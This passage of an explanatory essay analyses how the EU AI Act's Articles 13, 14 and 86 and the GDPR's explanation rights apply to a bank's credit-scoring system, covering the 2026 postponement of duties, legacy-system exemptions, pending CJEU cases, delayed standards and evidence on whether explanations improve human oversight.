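| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant learns the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Probably, if the score largely determined the refusal |
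| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The applicant learns how the system used her data to reach the result | No | Yes in practice; a counterfactual may be enough |

### When the duties apply

The GDPR rights already apply, but the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

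The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted the starting dates to depend partly on when standards and other compliance tools became available. The Council and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will apply even if the standards are not ready.

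#### Was the applicant's right postponed too?

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the bank's duties as a deployer. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that the amendments did not change this general date, except for provisions with dates of their own.

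In practice, the applicant probably can't use Article 86 yet. It covers high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The bank could argue that its system will not be high-risk until December 2027. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring.

Article 111(2) may be a bigger obstacle. It exempts from the Act providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date in December 2027, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. That includes every credit-scoring system in use today. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 as well as the duties in Chapter III.

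This exemption could last longer than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore use an older network for years without having to meet them. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as a caseworker's system, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

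People have already tried to use Article 86 in court. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a case in which a telecoms company sued a Bulgarian consumer over unpaid bills. The consumer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, and the Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions. EU Law Radar reproduces a question from a second case about whether Article 86 is satisfied if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional experience.

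That question matters for decision support because, if the answer were yes, the bank might satisfy the article by saying that an experienced officer had reviewed the score, and the applicant would learn nothing about why she was refused. Such a reply would be hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which requires an explanation of the decision's main elements. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) argued in May that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both had problems besides timing. One problem for the Bulgarian consumer seems to be that Annex III does not list the calculation of phone bills.

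The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86. They also state that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so changing the rights the CJEU has recognized would take separate legislation.

### Standards that are not ready

Article 13 doesn't define "sufficiently transparent". Much of its practical meaning should come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows these standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

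According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development.

A vendor can use that first standard to organize its work, but it still has no harmonised standard for whether a loan officer can interpret a score. Future standards for transparency might require only that each score come with a list of factors, which a vendor can check in minutes, or they might require tests in which officers use the system and have to recognize wrong scores. The first option would be much cheaper, but experiments with people give little reason to think it would ensure effective oversight.

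### Does explanation make oversight effective?

Articles 13 and 14 rest partly on the assumption that people who can interpret a system's output will supervise the system better. The experiments support this mainly where people could quickly check the explanation, as the factory workers could. Elsewhere, explanations often led people to accept more wrong advice. If a bank added attribution charts to comply with Article 14, its officers might therefore overrule fewer wrong scores.

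The provision on automation bias has a similar weakness. It requires the provider to enable officers to remain aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still be subject to it, so an on-screen warning might satisfy the wording without changing any decisions.

The Act goes further for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement relies on a procedure instead of on awareness or explanation. No similar rule applies to credit scoring, where it would be harder to arrange because a second person can't verify a predicted default.

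Explanation is only a small part of what the Act requires. High-risk systems must also meet standards for accuracy, data quality, testing and record-keeping, all of which can prevent mistakes before an officer sees a score. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the provider must assess its oversight measures in the technical documentation. None of these provisions explicitly requires an experiment, but a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the measures work for real users.

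The officer's working conditions may matter more than the format of the explanation. Article 26 requires the bank to give overseers the necessary support but lets it decide how to organize its resources. Four minutes per file may not be enough support for an officer who is supposed to notice a wrong score. Training may not help much either, since the 2026 amendments require the bank to support its staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee a particular level.

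### The applicant's right has a different purpose

These experiments measured whether professionals and members of the public made better decisions, so they are much weaker evidence against the applicant's right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The rights to do so can't fully protect people who don't first understand the reasons for the decision.

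The European Commission's *AI Act* page makes a similar argument for having rules. People often can't find out why a system produced a result, so it can be hard to judge whether it treated someone unfairly. This argument doesn't depend on officers catching more errors.

An applicant needs a true explanation, because a false one may lead her to contest the wrong point. Faithfulness therefore matters more for her than for an officer who can confirm the advice another way.

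A right to contest can also fail in practice. CK had an Austrian court decision in her favor in October 2019, but the CJEU ruled more than five years later, in February 2025. The dispute began with a contract for €10 a month. Few people would pursue a loan refusal for that long. To find out whether the right works, researchers would need to count how many applicants request explanations, how many then find mistakes, and how many get them corrected.

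### Do the rules demand too much?

Some critics, including Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo argues that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time. The list of duties is long. Before selling its loan system, the vendor must manage risks, document the system, keep records of its data, build in logging and oversight, set up a quality management system, assess its compliance and register the product. It must then monitor the system in use and keep the documents for ten years. Even the legislators acknowledged, in the introduction to the amendments, that the compliance burden had been heavier than expected.

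The amendments lightened some duties, for example by letting smaller companies use simplified documentation. Banks can also meet several of the quality management and monitoring requirements by following existing financial rules. The Act's requirements on explanations are more vague than strict, with so many phrases like "where applicable" and "as appropriate" that a vendor may find it hard to know what to build.

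The experiments give Raposo's criticism some support, since a bank could spend a lot on explanation tools that don't improve its officers' decisions. But they are a better reason to change what the rules require than to remove the rules. If a bank had to show that its officers catch wrong scores, it could drop an attribution chart that didn't help and spend the money on better data or more time per file.
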